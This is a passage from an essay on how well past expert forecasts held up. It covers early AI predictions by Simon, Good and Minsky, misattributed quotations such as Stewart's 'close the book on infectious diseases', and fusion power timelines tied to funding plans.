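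In the same interview Simon claimed that his other three predictions had come true within ten years, apart from a possible quibble over the word "most" in the one about psychology. His summary of them was easier to satisfy than the originals. He now described the theorem as "significant" and no longer mentioned that the computer had to discover it or that it had to be new. The music needed only to be of "aesthetic interest", and he reported that several professional musicians had found recordings of computer compositions from the University of Illinois interesting. But he had already said in the 1957 talk that a competent judge found the Illinois computer's music "aesthetically interesting", so by the test he used in 1994, the music prediction had come true before he made it.

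Other people have also changed the wording. Conversable Economist's version of the psychology prediction ends at "qualitative statements", omitting the words about computer programs that follow. That version would cover almost any theory a psychologist could put into words.

Simon never stopped defending his four predictions. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for a reference to the chess forecast, he replied that the four were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again in an equivalent position. The exchange survives as *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (Rapaport and Simon, 1998). Critics usually score only the chess prediction because it has a clear answer, while Simon scored all four under lenient rules. A fair score would judge all four by their original wording, and by that standard his claim to three successes looks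 much too generous.

One chess forecast erred by expecting too little of computers. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* quotes the chess player David Levy, who speculated in about 1973 that no program would gain the title of International Master before the turn of the century. He thought an electronic world champion belonged only in science fiction. Deep Blue beat the world champion 24 years later. Levy had changed his mind by 1979, after a hard-fought match against a computer. A list of chess forecasts that includes Simon but leaves out Levy would suggest that experts erred only by expecting too much.

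The statistician I. J. Good made several forecasts of a machine intelligent enough to improve on its own design. In 1962 he argued that researchers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend many times more to reach that of a human baby. For slightly more money they could have a "baby Newton", which they would educate and ask to design a better machine. An explosive advance in science would follow. He guessed the year as 1978 and the cost as about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten.

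Good then became more cautious. In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an "ultraintelligent machine" by the end of the century, and in 1970 he gave a date of 1994, give or take ten years. The table compares two of his forecasts with those of Simon and Minsky, counting a generation as 25 to 30 years.

| Forecast | Predicted date | Forecast ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: a computer is world chess champion | 1967 | 4 |
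| Good, 1962: machines cause an explosive advance in science | 1978 | At least 4 |
| Minsky, 1967: researchers have substantially solved AI | 1992 to 1997 | At least 2 |
| Good, 1970: an ultraintelligent machine exists | 1994 | At least 2.3 |
| Simon, 1994: a computer is world chess champion | 1997 | 1 |

The ratios for Good and Minsky run to the end of 2026, so they would be the same if someone argued that machines had reached these milestones this year. On any reasonable reading, the forecasts were much too early. Minsky's is the most open to argument, because he also wrote that "few compartments of intellect" would remain beyond machines, and many people might now agree. Even so, reaching that point took about twice as long as he expected.

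The choice of forecast matters as well as the choice of forecaster. Good's 1962 guess of 1978 gives a ratio of at least 4, while his considered view eight years later gives 2.3. Writers who want a striking failure will choose 1978, because it is a single year and came first, and leave out the later date, which had a margin of ten years on either side.

### What their colleagues expected

In the 1972 survey of computer scientists, all working in or close to the field, 27% expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years. They were the smallest group, but they should have been the largest if "give us 15 years", in Darrach's article of two years earlier, had been typical of the field. Part of the difference may come from Darrach's choice of people to interview, and part from the field's growing disappointment between 1970 and 1972.

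No computer had matched adult human intelligence across the board by 2022, 50 years after the survey, so the 42% who had said it would take more than 50 years were right and everyone else was too early. This supports part of the critics' case, because most of the researchers were too optimistic even in a sample that nobody chose for its failures. But the most common answer was correct, and few respondents gave a timetable close to the one in Life.

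The survey seems not to have asked how confident people were, so a respondent who chose 20 to 50 years may have thought a longer wait almost as likely. The next expert survey on the question that Muehlhauser knew of was from 2005, so individuals' public statements are almost the only evidence for the more than 30 years in between.

Some of those people were more cautious than Simon and Minsky. Muehlhauser cites Licklider as an example. Licklider's own allowance of up to 500 years was cautious, but the Air Force estimate he quoted, 1980, was close to Simon's date.

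Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, is a better example. At the 1961 panel he said computers had so far simulated thought with only "qualified success", and that pattern recognition, judgment and insight were unusually difficult for them. He suspected that such tasks might need a different kind of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had a simple function. He thought designing one might be "very difficult for humans".

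Shannon did not say when machines would become smarter than people, but he did date some narrower forecasts. In 1963 he expected remarkable advances over the next ten or twenty years in heuristic programming, the rule-of-thumb approach that Simon favoured. He did not expect attempts to imitate the brain's nerve cells to produce spectacular results "within the next decade or two" without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The second forecast was right, since funding for neural networks had dwindled to almost nothing by the 1970s. Lists of early predictions about AI rarely include it, although Shannon was one of the most famous scientists in the field.

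### How far people exaggerate the early hype

Muehlhauser concluded that the early hype was real, but that people commonly exaggerate what some of the best-known predictions implied. The genuine forecasts by Simon, Good and Minsky support his view that the hype was real, as does testimony from people who knew the field. According to one account, young researchers believed that the essence of great chess playing would reveal the core of human thought, which would help to explain why Simon's group expected so much from chess. The roboticist Hans Moravec later recalled that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade, but this recollection deserves some of the same caution as Minsky's memory of his own realism.

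Muehlhauser based the second half on the doubts about the Life article, the context of Simon's 1960 sentence and the existence of cautious colleagues. The doubts and the cautious colleagues hold up well as evidence. The context is weaker evidence than he thought, because Simon's sentence, read in context, still makes the same claim about what machines would be able to do. Muehlhauser described his conclusions as impressions. He had read or skimmed several histories and traced many of the predictions to their sources, and he wanted to know whether other readers would reach the same conclusions.

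Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics had less motive to write than optimists who expected thinking machines in twenty years. This is plausible, since sceptics had no such news to announce and could work on smaller problems instead. But he could not confirm it, because apart from Shannon he found no AI scientist of the period who had published a pessimistic forecast. Sceptics may have kept quiet, or there may have been few of them.

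The 1972 survey supports the first explanation, and so does the pattern of publication after the early disappointments. A later search for dated forecasts of human-level AI found only three by individuals from 1971 to 1992, although the field was active and its researchers had plenty of opinions. Some critics did write at length, however. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a long attack on AI research in 1965, which Muehlhauser judged largely correct. But Dreyfus was an outsider whose work was criticism, while a sceptical engineer would have had to take time away from research to write it.

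Writers who use the old quotations against new claims rarely allow for any of this. In 1983, *A little quiz*, a review in The New York Review of Books, discussed a book that promised machines able to reason and understand speech. The reviewer asked what computer enthusiasts had boasted of before, answered "One example will do", and quoted Simon and Newell's announcement that machines could already think, learn and create. The quotation is accurate, but one example cannot show what most researchers in the field believed.

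At least one chess expert disagreed with Simon from the start. In a recollection on Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page, he says he laughed when he heard that a computer would be champion within ten years. He had read the articles about the program behind the forecast, and he "knew too much about chess". He was right that it would not happen within ten years, but he dates Simon's talk to 1956 and gives no forecast of his own.

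## Famous misjudgements with no source or a doubtful one

Minsky denied making the remark that Life attributed to him in 1970, but anyone can look up the issue. Several other famous misjudgements have no known source from the time. The best studied is a remark credited to William Stewart, US Surgeon General from 1965 to 1969 and so the federal government's chief spokesman on public health. He supposedly said that the country could "close the book on infectious diseases" because medicine had won its war against pestilence. AIDS and drug-resistant bacteria later made this look absurd, and doctors and journalists still quote it as a warning against complacency.

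### The search for Stewart's remark

Brad Spellberg, an infectious disease specialist, had repeated the quotation in print. In a letter to a medical journal, *Dr. William H. Stewart* (Spellberg, 2008), he reported that he had searched for the original for five years and not found it. Almost everyone who used the quotation had taken it from another writer, and many of the citations were circular. The historian's office of the US Public Health Service had not found a source either, and when it asked Stewart, he could not recall whether he had said it.

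Spellberg and Taylor-Blake (2013), in *On the exoneration of Dr. William H. Stewart*, describe a fuller search. They went through ten databases of newspapers, journals, books, medical papers and congressional records, combining Stewart's name or title with phrases such as "close the book" and "won the war". They also reviewed his testimony to Congress from 1966 to 1970 and scanned the testimony of other health officials. They found no original, and nothing from before May 1989 that linked Stewart to the idea that infectious disease was finished. After that, the accounts multiplied:

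| Published | Where | Supposed occasion | What Stewart supposedly said |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 May 1989 | The New York Times | A speech in 1969 | Scientists had "probed most frontiers of knowledge" about infectious diseases |
| 30 May 1989 | Newsday | To Congress in 1969 | It was time to "close the book on infectious diseases" |
| 1991 | Business Week | 1969, no place given | Science had won the war on microbes |
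| 1992 | A textbook chapter | A speech at Johns Hopkins University in 1969 | Infectious diseases were now "of marginal interest" in the United States |
| 1994 | *The Coming Plague*, a bestseller | A meeting of state health officers in 1967 | It was time to close the book, now without quotation marks |

Both 1989 articles covered a conference on emerging viruses in Washington, which Stewart did not attend. One of the organisers wrote the textbook chapter, and his footnote gives the best clue to what the speakers had in mind. He got the story from someone who had not heard the speech either, but had learned of it from people who remembered it. They said Stewart gave the speech at the opening of a new building at Johns Hopkins.

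Spellberg and Taylor-Blake asked the university's medical archive for the speech. The archive had nothing by Stewart from 1969, but it had a speech he gave on 18 September 1968, when the School of Hygiene and Public Health dedicated a building. In it Stewart praised the achievements of microbiology and said that its use had "just about caught up with the frontiers of public need". He thought public health would have to turn to conditions with many causes, which scientists understood much less well. But he said that gaps remained in the knowledge of infections and that "maintenance of a vigilant effort will always be required". The "frontiers of knowledge" in The New York Times may be someone's faulty memory of his "frontiers of public need".

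The text of the 1967 speech cited in *The Coming Plague* survives too. In it, Stewart told the state health officers that "warning flags are still flying in the communicable disease field". Laurie Garrett wrote both the book and the earlier Newsday article. In the book, she moved the remark from Congress to the state health officers and changed its date by two years.

Spellberg and Taylor-Blake conclude that Stewart never made the statement. That goes slightly beyond their evidence, because a database search cannot rule out an offhand remark that nobody printed, and Stewart didn't deny making it. But if a Surgeon General had told Congress that infectious disease was over, there would almost certainly be a transcript. The story most likely comes from a speech in which he said nearly the opposite. After this search, anyone who still uses the quotation ought to provide a source.

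Stewart's real views were less quotable. In 1971 he told The New York Times that American death rates had stopped falling in about 1950, partly because doctors had already controlled infections so well that little room remained for further dramatic gains. He was explaining a past trend rather than making a prediction. He came closest to a misjudgement with the line about having caught up with public need, which looked too confident once AIDS appeared.

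### How people used the quotation

Writers often used the remark in arguments about money. Business Week followed it with figures for the National Institutes of Health, whose budget more than doubled from 1970 to 1975 while funding for infectious disease research grew by only 20%, so the field's share of the budget fell by at least 40%. The article gave no evidence that Stewart's declaration caused this, and he had left office in 1969, but readers would naturally blame the declaration. *The Superbug Threat*, a 1998 comment piece in the Los Angeles Times, admitted to "a certain satisfaction in puncturing the arrogance of experts" like Stewart, then argued that doctors, farmers and officials had overused antibiotics.

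Some people kept using the quotation after they began to doubt it. In *The Epidemic of Antibiotic-Resistant Infections*, Spellberg, Guidos and colleagues (2008) urged American doctors to campaign for new antibiotics after Congress failed to pass a bill to encourage their development. They said Stewart was "alleged" to have made the remark and warned that it might well be apocryphal. They still wrote that it "clearly reflects the general sentiment in the medical community at the time", though a quotation with no known speaker is poor evidence of what a whole profession believed.

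Other scholars repeated Stewart's supposed remark as fact. Butler (2012), in *Infectious disease emergence and global change*, wrote that Stewart had "announced" in 1969 that the time had come to close the book. He called this and a 1979 statement by a later Surgeon General, Julius Richmond, premature and optimistic forecasts. Butler had no obvious motive to exaggerate past complacency, since his main argument was that experts now worry too much about novel infections compared with existing ones. He seems to have trusted the literature. Less than four months after Butler's paper appeared, the same journal published Spellberg and Taylor-Blake's article.

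Twenty-three days after their article appeared, the editor of the BMJ, a leading British medical journal, opened a column with another version of the story. In *Antimicrobial resistance*, Godlee (2013) misspelt Stewart's name as "Steward" and quoted him as declaring that "the war against infectious diseases has been won". She was supporting a call by England's chief medical officer for urgent action on drug resistance, and her argument did not depend on what Stewart had said.

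In *Statement on Antimicrobial Resistance*, Surgeon General David Satcher (1999) had already made the point without mentioning Stewart. He told a Senate subcommittee that "some experts" three decades earlier had predicted the end of infectious diseases as a significant problem, and that this optimism was premature. His account is less vivid than the Stewart story, but it is accurate, because some experts did say such things.

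### Did doctors believe it anyway?

Spellberg and Taylor-Blake suggest that writers keep the argument but replace Stewart with people whose statements can be verified. They describe the belief that medicine had conquered infectious disease as pervasive from 1948 to the mid-1980s, and cite seven publications. Two were published after 2000 and look back on the period. The other five are by only three people, including the Nobel laureate Macfarlane Burnet and Robert Petersdorf, a leading American specialist in infectious diseases.

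Petersdorf's comments are also weaker evidence than they appear. In 1978 he wrote that he could not conceive of a need for 309 more infectious disease specialists "unless they spend their time culturing each other". He was joking about staffing, and a doctor could agree that the country was training too many specialists and still expect serious infections to continue.

Burnet and his colleague David White wrote of a "virtual absence of serious infectious disease" in the affluent West. Salmon, Karani and Thomas (2026), in *Novel interventions for the prevention and control of communicable diseases*, think it not altogether fair that people often use this remark to characterise the optimism of the period. It matters that Burnet and White limited their claim to rich countries, since most deaths from infection occurred elsewhere.

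*Emerging infectious diseases*, a journal article, quotes a forecast that the future of infectious disease would be "very dull", provided that "no major catastrophes occur". The article says that HIV crushed the optimism of the 1970s, but a defender could reply that HIV was the sort of catastrophe the forecaster had excluded. If epidemics on that scale don't count, not much could have proved the forecast wrong.

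Weber (2025), in *ASHE careers*, recalls telling Brian MacMahon, who chaired the epidemiology department at Harvard's School of Public Health, that he wanted to study the epidemiology of infectious diseases. MacMahon called it a bad idea because "we know everything there is to know" about them. Weber heard this himself and describes it as a direct quotation, so it is better evidence than anything against Stewart. But he recalled the conversation many years later, as a story about advice he was right to ignore.

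These sources show that some eminent people thought infectious disease was nearly finished, at least in rich countries, but not how many of their colleagues agreed. Replacing Stewart with Burnet makes the anecdote true, but we would need something like the 1972 survey of computer scientists to know how common the belief was.

### Five computers, 640K and the end of invention

Famous remarks about technology have an even worse record. The journalist Kevin Maney, who wrote a book about Thomas Watson of IBM, checked about six that people in the industry often repeat and found only one legitimate, according to Ed Bott's *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005). He chose them because they were famous, so the proportion is weak evidence about quotations in general, but it is a reason to doubt the ones that turn up in speeches and sales talks.

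He doubted, for example, Watson's supposed statement in 1943 that there was a world market for about five computers. The earliest known mention, according to Sciencebase's *Predictive text* (2015), is a 1986 post on Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups. The post appeared 30 years after Watson's death and may have drawn on a column in the San Diego Evening Tribune.

The remark that there was a world market for about five computers, usually credited to Thomas Watson Sr. of IBM, most likely comes from a speech by his son. Freakonomics reports this explanation from the *Yale Book of Quotations*, which took it from an IBM source. On 28 April 1953, Thomas Watson Jr. told IBM's annual stockholders' meeting that the company had taken the plans for its new IBM 701 computer to some 20 organisations, expecting five orders, and "came home with orders for 18". He was reporting good news: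 IBM had underestimated demand by a factor of 3.6, but only for one model among about 20 potential customers, and it found out during the tour. If this is the origin, retellers kept the number five but moved the remark back ten years, attributed it to Watson's more famous father and applied it to every computer in the world.

Other people at the time did expect the world to need very few computers. *Three digital computers* (JJJRLandau, 2008), a message to a mailing list on language, cites a similar remark in Lord Bowden's 1969 lecture. In 1950 Bowden had joined Ferranti, a British company that was finishing one of the first commercial computers. He described visiting Douglas Hartree, who had more experience than anyone else with specialised calculating machines. Bowden was recalling their conversation almost 20 years later, so his evidence is second-hand, but he did take part in it.

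Reference works and magazines treat the Watson remark inconsistently. The IEEE Computer Society's biography of Watson prints it under the heading "Quotation", with a note that it is probably apocryphal. Quartz calls it disputed but still attributes it to a "specific cognitive failure", the assumption that computers would always be as large and expensive as they were in 1943. Some people may have thought this way, but there is no evidence that Watson did.

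Scientific American's *Use It Better*, another list of bad predictions, prints Watson's remark as genuine but warns readers about one credited to Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. Gates supposedly said in 1981 that 640K of computer memory "ought to be enough for anybody". The magazine found no evidence that he said it, Gates emphatically denies it, and the quote isn't known to derive from any real statement.

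The same list contains three genuine forecasts in which Gates expected too much of technology. In 1987 he believed that OS/2, now largely forgotten, was destined to be the most important operating system of all time. In 2002 he predicted that Windows tablets would be the most popular kind of PC sold in America within five years. In 2004 he said that spam would be solved in two years, but it still made up over 90% of all email when the list appeared. People who know Gates only through the 640K remark would think he tended to expect too little of technology.

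The oldest of these stories is about the US Patent Office. In the usual version, its commissioner, Charles Duell, told President McKinley in 1899 that the office should close because "everything that can be invented has been invented". Barry Popik's *Everything that can be invented has been invented* traces the words to a joke set in a publisher's office, printed in the 1899 almanac of the British humour magazine Punch. In 1920 a writer mentioned an 1833 letter in which someone had resigned from the Patent Office because there was nothing left to invent. By 1939 the letter was being dated to 1883, perhaps because somebody misread a digit.

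Eber Jeffery's 1940 study found no evidence that anyone had resigned from the patent office because there was nothing left to invent, according to Faktoider's *Everything that can be invented has been invented*. Jeffery suggested that the story might go back to Henry Ellsworth, an earlier commissioner. In his 1843 report to Congress, Ellsworth wrote that the yearly advance of the arts "taxes our credulity" and seemed to foretell a time when improvement would end. In context, this reads as a compliment to inventors. O'Toole (2023), in *Anecdote Origin*, reviewed the cases against Ellsworth and Duell and reported no significant evidence for either.

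The remark would also have been strange coming from Duell. Laser Focus World's *Everything that can be invented has been* notes that the number of patents his office granted each year rose from 435 in 1837 to 25,527 in 1899, the year he supposedly made the remark. Duell was enthusiastic about the inventions of the new century, and almost wished he could live his life over again to see "the wonders which are at the threshold".

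### Rutherford's "moonshine"

Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, did use the word "moonshine" when he spoke about splitting atoms to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in September 1933. People have since quoted him as saying that atomic energy was moonshine. Scientists in Germany discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and the atomic bomb followed within seven years.

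The physics blog post *Advent calendar #23* (Backreaction, 2011) reprints two reports from that month. In The Times of 12 September, Rutherford said that these processes might release much more energy than the proton supplied, but that "on the average we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". He called it a very poor and inefficient method, and said that people who hoped to get power from "the transformation of the atoms" were "talking moonshine".

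"This way" meant firing protons at atoms with the new accelerator that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built in Rutherford's laboratory and used in 1932 to split lithium nuclei. Suppose accelerating each proton takes an energy *e*, a fraction *p* of the protons split a nucleus, and each split releases an energy *E*. The beam produces more energy than it uses only if *pE* is greater than *e*. Rutherford knew that *E* was much larger than *e*, but nearly all the protons missed, so *p* was far too small. He was right, and nobody has built a power station on that principle. Backreaction compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter made at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

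The qualifier only partly excuses him, because the sentence with "moonshine" in it refers to the transformation of atoms in general, and a reader of The Times could reasonably have taken it to cover every method. Within four days, the scientific journal Nature had reported the remark without the qualifier. Its issue of 16 September reported a "timely word of warning" to people who looked for power in atomic transmutations, and called such expectations "the merest moonshine".

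A better method was already conceivable. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932. Because it has no electric charge, a nucleus does not repel it as it repels a proton. Later in 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard, who had been bothered by the moonshine remark, thought of a chain reaction, in which neutrons split nuclei and release more neutrons to split others. According to Science News' *Atomic Anatomy*, Rutherford noted that neutrons might make it possible to release atomic energy on a large scale, but he knew of no source that could supply enough of them and thought the prospect did "not look very promising". Fission turned out to be that source, but Rutherford died in 1937, a year before its discovery.

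The historian John Jenkin, whom Backreaction quotes, goes further and argues that Rutherford understood that neutrons might unlock nuclear energy but played it down in public, as part of "a quite deliberate policy to disguise and postpone" a terrible new weapon. Rutherford had worried about this danger during the First World War, when he remarked that a pound of radium held as much energy as 100 million pounds of coal. He said he was not eager for anyone to learn how to release it quickly before the world had learned to live without war.

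Jenkin may be right that Rutherford deliberately told the public something other than what he expected, but the evidence doesn't require it. A physicist who knew of no large source of neutrons could have been both sincerely doubtful in 1933 and relieved. If Jenkin is right, the remark is an extreme case of publication bias, and it would be a mistake to count it as a failed forecast.

### Errors in both directions, and how they reach famous people

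Stewart's supposed remark is too optimistic about how soon a problem would go away. The remarks about patents, computers and memory are too pessimistic about technology, and so is Rutherford's as people usually quote it. This split isn't evidence of how experts usually err, because people preserved these five remarks for being funny or alarming. None of them includes a date, so nobody can calculate a forecast ratio for any of them, even Rutherford's, which is genuine.

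Retellers also credited several of the remarks to more important speakers, as people do when they attribute other people's sayings to Churchill. They credited the joke in Punch to the head of the Patent Office and moved the Watson story from son to father. They attributed to Stewart, the most senior public health official in the country, an attitude that some doctors really held. This can happen without dishonesty, because if ten people misremember who said something, an audience will find the version with the best-known speaker worth repeating.

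Writers make the attribution look well supported by copying one another. In 1984 Christopher Cerf and Victor Navasky printed the Duell remark in *The Experts Speak*, a collection of experts' false statements, and in 1985 the company TRW used it in advertisements about wrong predictions. Samuel Sass, a librarian who was certain that the remark was spurious, wrote to TRW's advertising manager to ask for the primary source, and the manager referred him to two books.

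Checking a quotation takes more effort than it is worth to any one writer. An article on antibiotics uses the Stewart quotation in a single sentence, and most of its readers already believe it, whereas Spellberg took five years to conclude that he could not find a source. Long delays also make checking harder. The first newspaper reports appeared twenty-one years after Stewart's speech at Johns Hopkins, and the people then passing the story on had not been in the audience. Within another five years, writers had placed the speech at three different venues.

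Corrections spread slowly. In posts collected by Altmetric, which tracks online mentions of research, Spellberg complains that he thought he and Taylor-Blake "had driven a stake through the heart" of the legend, but it keeps coming back. In other posts, doctors admit to having used the quotation and thank him for correcting them. *Antimicrobial resistance within the one health lens*, a paper from July 2026, warns that the remark is probably an urban legend, but attributes the legend to "a U.S. general surgeon".

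## Fusion power as "always thirty years away"

The joke that fusion power is thirty years away, and always will be, is not attributed to a named forecaster, so nobody can trace it to a speech as Spellberg tried with Stewart's remark. It stands in for some 70 years of forecasts by different people. A few were plainly wrong, others depended on budgets that governments never provided, and some of the most cautious have been right so far.

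Fusion, the process that powers the Sun, releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. The fuel for fusion power is usually two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium. It must reach about 100 million degrees and stay hot and dense long enough to release at least as much energy as was used to heat it, a point called break-even. Most research programmes hold the fuel in magnetic fields, often in a doughnut-shaped machine called a tokamak, while others compress a small pellet with lasers. No fusion plant has yet supplied electricity to a grid.

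### The changing number in the joke

In 1990 the physicist Robert Park told BusinessWeek that people had been saying fusion was 30 years away and always would be, "Except now, it seems to be 60 years away." This is the earliest printed example in Barry Popik's *Nuclear fusion is just 30 years away—and always will be*, but Park already treated the joke as old. The number of years varies between versions. In 2006 a newsgroup user remembered it as 40, and another replied that fusion had been 40 years away 30 years earlier and was now only 25, so it would be about a fortnight away by the end of the 23rd century. *On Fire for Fusion*, the Wilson Quarterly's summary of a 1996 article, gave the number as 20.

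According to Popik, the joke copies an older one, that Brazil is the country of the future and always will be. The word "always" therefore came from the older joke and didn't require any study of fusion forecasts. Journalists often repeat the fusion joke to introduce good news. The BBC used it in 2014 to report that Lockheed Martin planned a compact reactor in under a decade. Phys.org used it in 2015 for an MIT design that might take as little as a decade, but neither project has yet produced a power plant.

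Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, proposed a more exact version of the saying. In his 60 years around the field, he wrote, the reactor was 10 years away when the research programmes were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and so on. Such forecasts could be reasonable. Under the Pareto model with α equal to 1, a forecaster who knew only that a problem had remained unsolved after 30 years of steady effort should guess another 30, and keep moving the date back as the work continued. Fusion researchers, however, thought they knew more about the problem than how long it had gone unsolved.

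Turchi also recalled that people used to tell the same joke, with the same 30 years, about electric rocket propulsion. Hundreds of spacecraft now use it, and people no longer tell the joke. This is another example of survivorship bias, because people stop telling such jokes once the technology arrives.

### Dated forecasts from 1955 to 1972

The earliest forecasts had some of the shortest timelines. GAO's *Fusion* (1979), a review by the US Congress's auditors, describes 1950s predictions that a demonstration reactor would be running within 10 years.

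In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that within two decades "a method will be found for liberating fusion energy in a controlled manner", as quoted by Gateway House, an Indian think tank. Time reported a much stronger prediction, that fusion would supply useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought he was being conservative. Bhabha seems to have accepted the stronger version, because Time reported from the next Geneva conference, in 1958, that he still expected fusion electricity by 1975.

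Whether Bhabha's prediction failed depends on how it is read. At the 1958 conference, an American scientist said there seemed no reason to doubt that a machine called Scylla was producing thermonuclear reactions. On the loosest reading, the method Bhabha predicted had therefore arrived 17 years early, but if he meant generating electricity, it is more than 50 years late. The second reading is fairer, since he said the method would solve the world's energy problems forever.

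Most of his colleagues were more careful. Nearly all the scientists at the 1958 conference agreed that practical fusion power was many years off, and Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, guessed that it would not come before the end of the century. He was right, but his forecast has no forecast ratio because it gave no date by which fusion power would arrive.

In February 1968, David Rose of MIT gave a longer estimate. He told Science News that full-scale development "could begin within five years" and that it "might take 20 to 30 years beyond that" to reach the power grid, according to the extract reprinted in Temming's *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn't delivered clean energy*. That gives a range of 1993 to 2003. The magazine's headline, "Power within 30 years", left out the first five years and both of Rose's hedges. Even 2003 was much too early, and in the extract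 Rose did not make his estimate conditional on funding.

*Fusion* (Post, 1971) was more optimistic. Richard Post, who led research on one kind of magnetic machine at the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory in California, expected the first applications in the 1980s and the economic side of fusion to be "in full swing by 1990". His main evidence was a series of successful experiments. A Moscow tokamak called T-3 had held fuel at about 10 million degrees for about 10 milliseconds, within a factor of three of what theory allowed. A steady reactor would need to hold fuel at roughly ten times that temperature for between tenths of a second and a second.

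Post called these the predictions "of an optimist, but I hope not those of a fool". He said that no decisive experiment had yet proved fusion feasible. His timetable, he added, required the next five years of physics to go as he projected, a growing research budget, and more engineering work. OODA Loop's *Fusion, forever the energy of tomorrow?* reprints a recent retelling that keeps the word "optimist" but omits the budget condition.

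Other experts of the time gave later dates. Clement and Reupke, in *Comparative Evaluation of Solar, Fission, Fusion, and Fossil Energy Resources*, a report for NASA, set several of these dates beside Post's chart. Herman Postma of Oak Ridge National Laboratory allowed at least 30 years from the mid-1980s to reach commercial acceptability, which means 2015 or later. Two other researchers put a large prototype 10 to 50 years away, depending on effort and on the difficulties ahead. A congressional task force wrote in December 1972 that even the most optimistic advocates did not expect commercial use before the late 1990s, evidently overlooking Post, who expected it sooner. Robert Mills of Princeton, who was more moderate than Post, still believed that most people who knew the field expected practical fusion power by the end of the century, but it had not arrived by then.

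### Five budgets and five dates

The US government's best-known fusion forecast gave a date for each level of spending. It appeared in *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), a forerunner of the Department of Energy. ERDA's planners reasoned that others would decide how much the country needed fusion and how much to spend on it, so they drew up five paths, called Logics. The costs below are in 1978 dollars and run from 1978 until a demonstration reactor starts up.

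| Path | How the work proceeds | Demonstration reactor | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Research continues at an arbitrary level | "Might never be built" | No total |
| II | New projects wait until money is free | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
| III | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Teams tackle a great many problems in parallel | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
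| V | The government meets every reasonable request at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Path II is slower than path IV but costs more, because the government has to keep the laboratories running for about 12 more years. Path V costs the most because it requires many more machines, and its construction bill is nearly twice that of path IV.

The dates depended on technical results as well as money. On path III, a large tokamak, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR), would start in 1981, followed by bigger test machines, an experimental power reactor in the early 1990s and the demonstration reactor in 1998. In 1979 the planners would grade tokamak physics and engineering as good, fair or poor. Good results would bring the demonstration reactor forward to 1995, weaker results would delay it to 2005, and poor results would lead to a reassessment with no date. A redrawn chart that circulates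 online shows only the budgets and labels the lowest line "fusion never", which is firmer than the planners' "might".

Actual spending began near the middle of the range. In fiscal year 1979, magnetic fusion received $356 million, according to GAO, between the $291 million called for by path II and the $430 million called for by path III. In October 1980 President Carter signed an act that set out a 20-year, $20 billion effort to build a demonstration plant by about the end of the century. But the energy crisis was ending, and the government never carried out the act (Dean 2004, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program*). Stephen Dean chaired the planning committee in 1976.

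In 1990 the magnetic fusion budget was $318 million. Prices had roughly doubled since 1978, so this was worth about $160 million in the plan's 1978 dollars, around a quarter of what path II required that year. The 1997 budget of $225 million was worth about $90 million, less than a sixth of path II. At that rate the United States would have needed more than 150 years to spend the roughly $15 billion the planners thought a reactor would cost.

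### How to score a forecast when its condition fails

The forecasts for Paths II to V can't be scored as right or wrong, because the funding they depended on never came. They resemble a builder's promise to finish a house in a year if the client pays monthly, when the client stops paying in March. A scorer should set them aside, and a writer who lists "fusion by 1998" as a failed government promise has left out the funding condition, which matters most. Path I is the only one whose condition roughly held. Its forecast has come true so far, but this is weak evidence of foresight because "might never be built" is almost impossible to get wrong.

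Unlike Simon, who excused his chess forecast only afterwards, Post stated his conditions in advance, and the budget condition held for the five years he called critical. *Starpower*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, shows US fusion funding rising fivefold, from $33.3 million in 1972 to $166.3 million in 1976, a large increase even after inflation. Post's condition that the physics go as planned deserves less weight, because he was predicting how the physics would go. His third condition, that engineering work would grow, failed in the 1980s, so he can partly blame the budget for his missed 1990 forecast.

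A programme's budget can also depend on its results. Congress cut fusion funding by a third in 1996, partly, according to Dean, because it had lost patience with delays to an international reactor project. Those delays had mostly financial causes. In general, though, a programme that misses its early targets is likely to lose funding, and its supporters can then blame later failures on the cuts.

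### Whether the money would have been enough

In *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research centre, argues that for much of its history fusion received too little money to solve all the necessary problems. Funding surged during the oil crisis of the 1970s and collapsed when oil prices fell, and the American programme stagnated for 20 years. The budget figures support this history, but they don't show that a better-funded programme would have succeeded by 1998, and forecasts made when money was plentiful suggest that it would have run late.

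GAO found that the government spent nearly one and a half times as much on fusion in the six years to 1979 as in the previous 23. In 1970 officials had told Congress that they would prove the scientific feasibility of magnetic fusion by 1980. In 1973 they said the programme was slightly ahead of schedule and would reach break-even in the late 1970s. By 1979 they expected break-even in the mid-1980s, and did not expect significant amounts of commercial fusion energy until 2025 to 2050. Officials seeking funding have a reason to publish hopeful forecasts, and GAO complained that the Department of Energy's budget requests did not balance their optimism with a description of how far the work had got.

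TFTR allows a more direct test, because the government did pay for it. The planners forecast its construction well but its physics badly. It started in 1982, about a year later than planned, but its best-known result, 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, came only in 1994, and it closed in 1997 without a clear break-even. JET, a larger European tokamak, also fell short, producing 16 megawatts from 24 megawatts of input.

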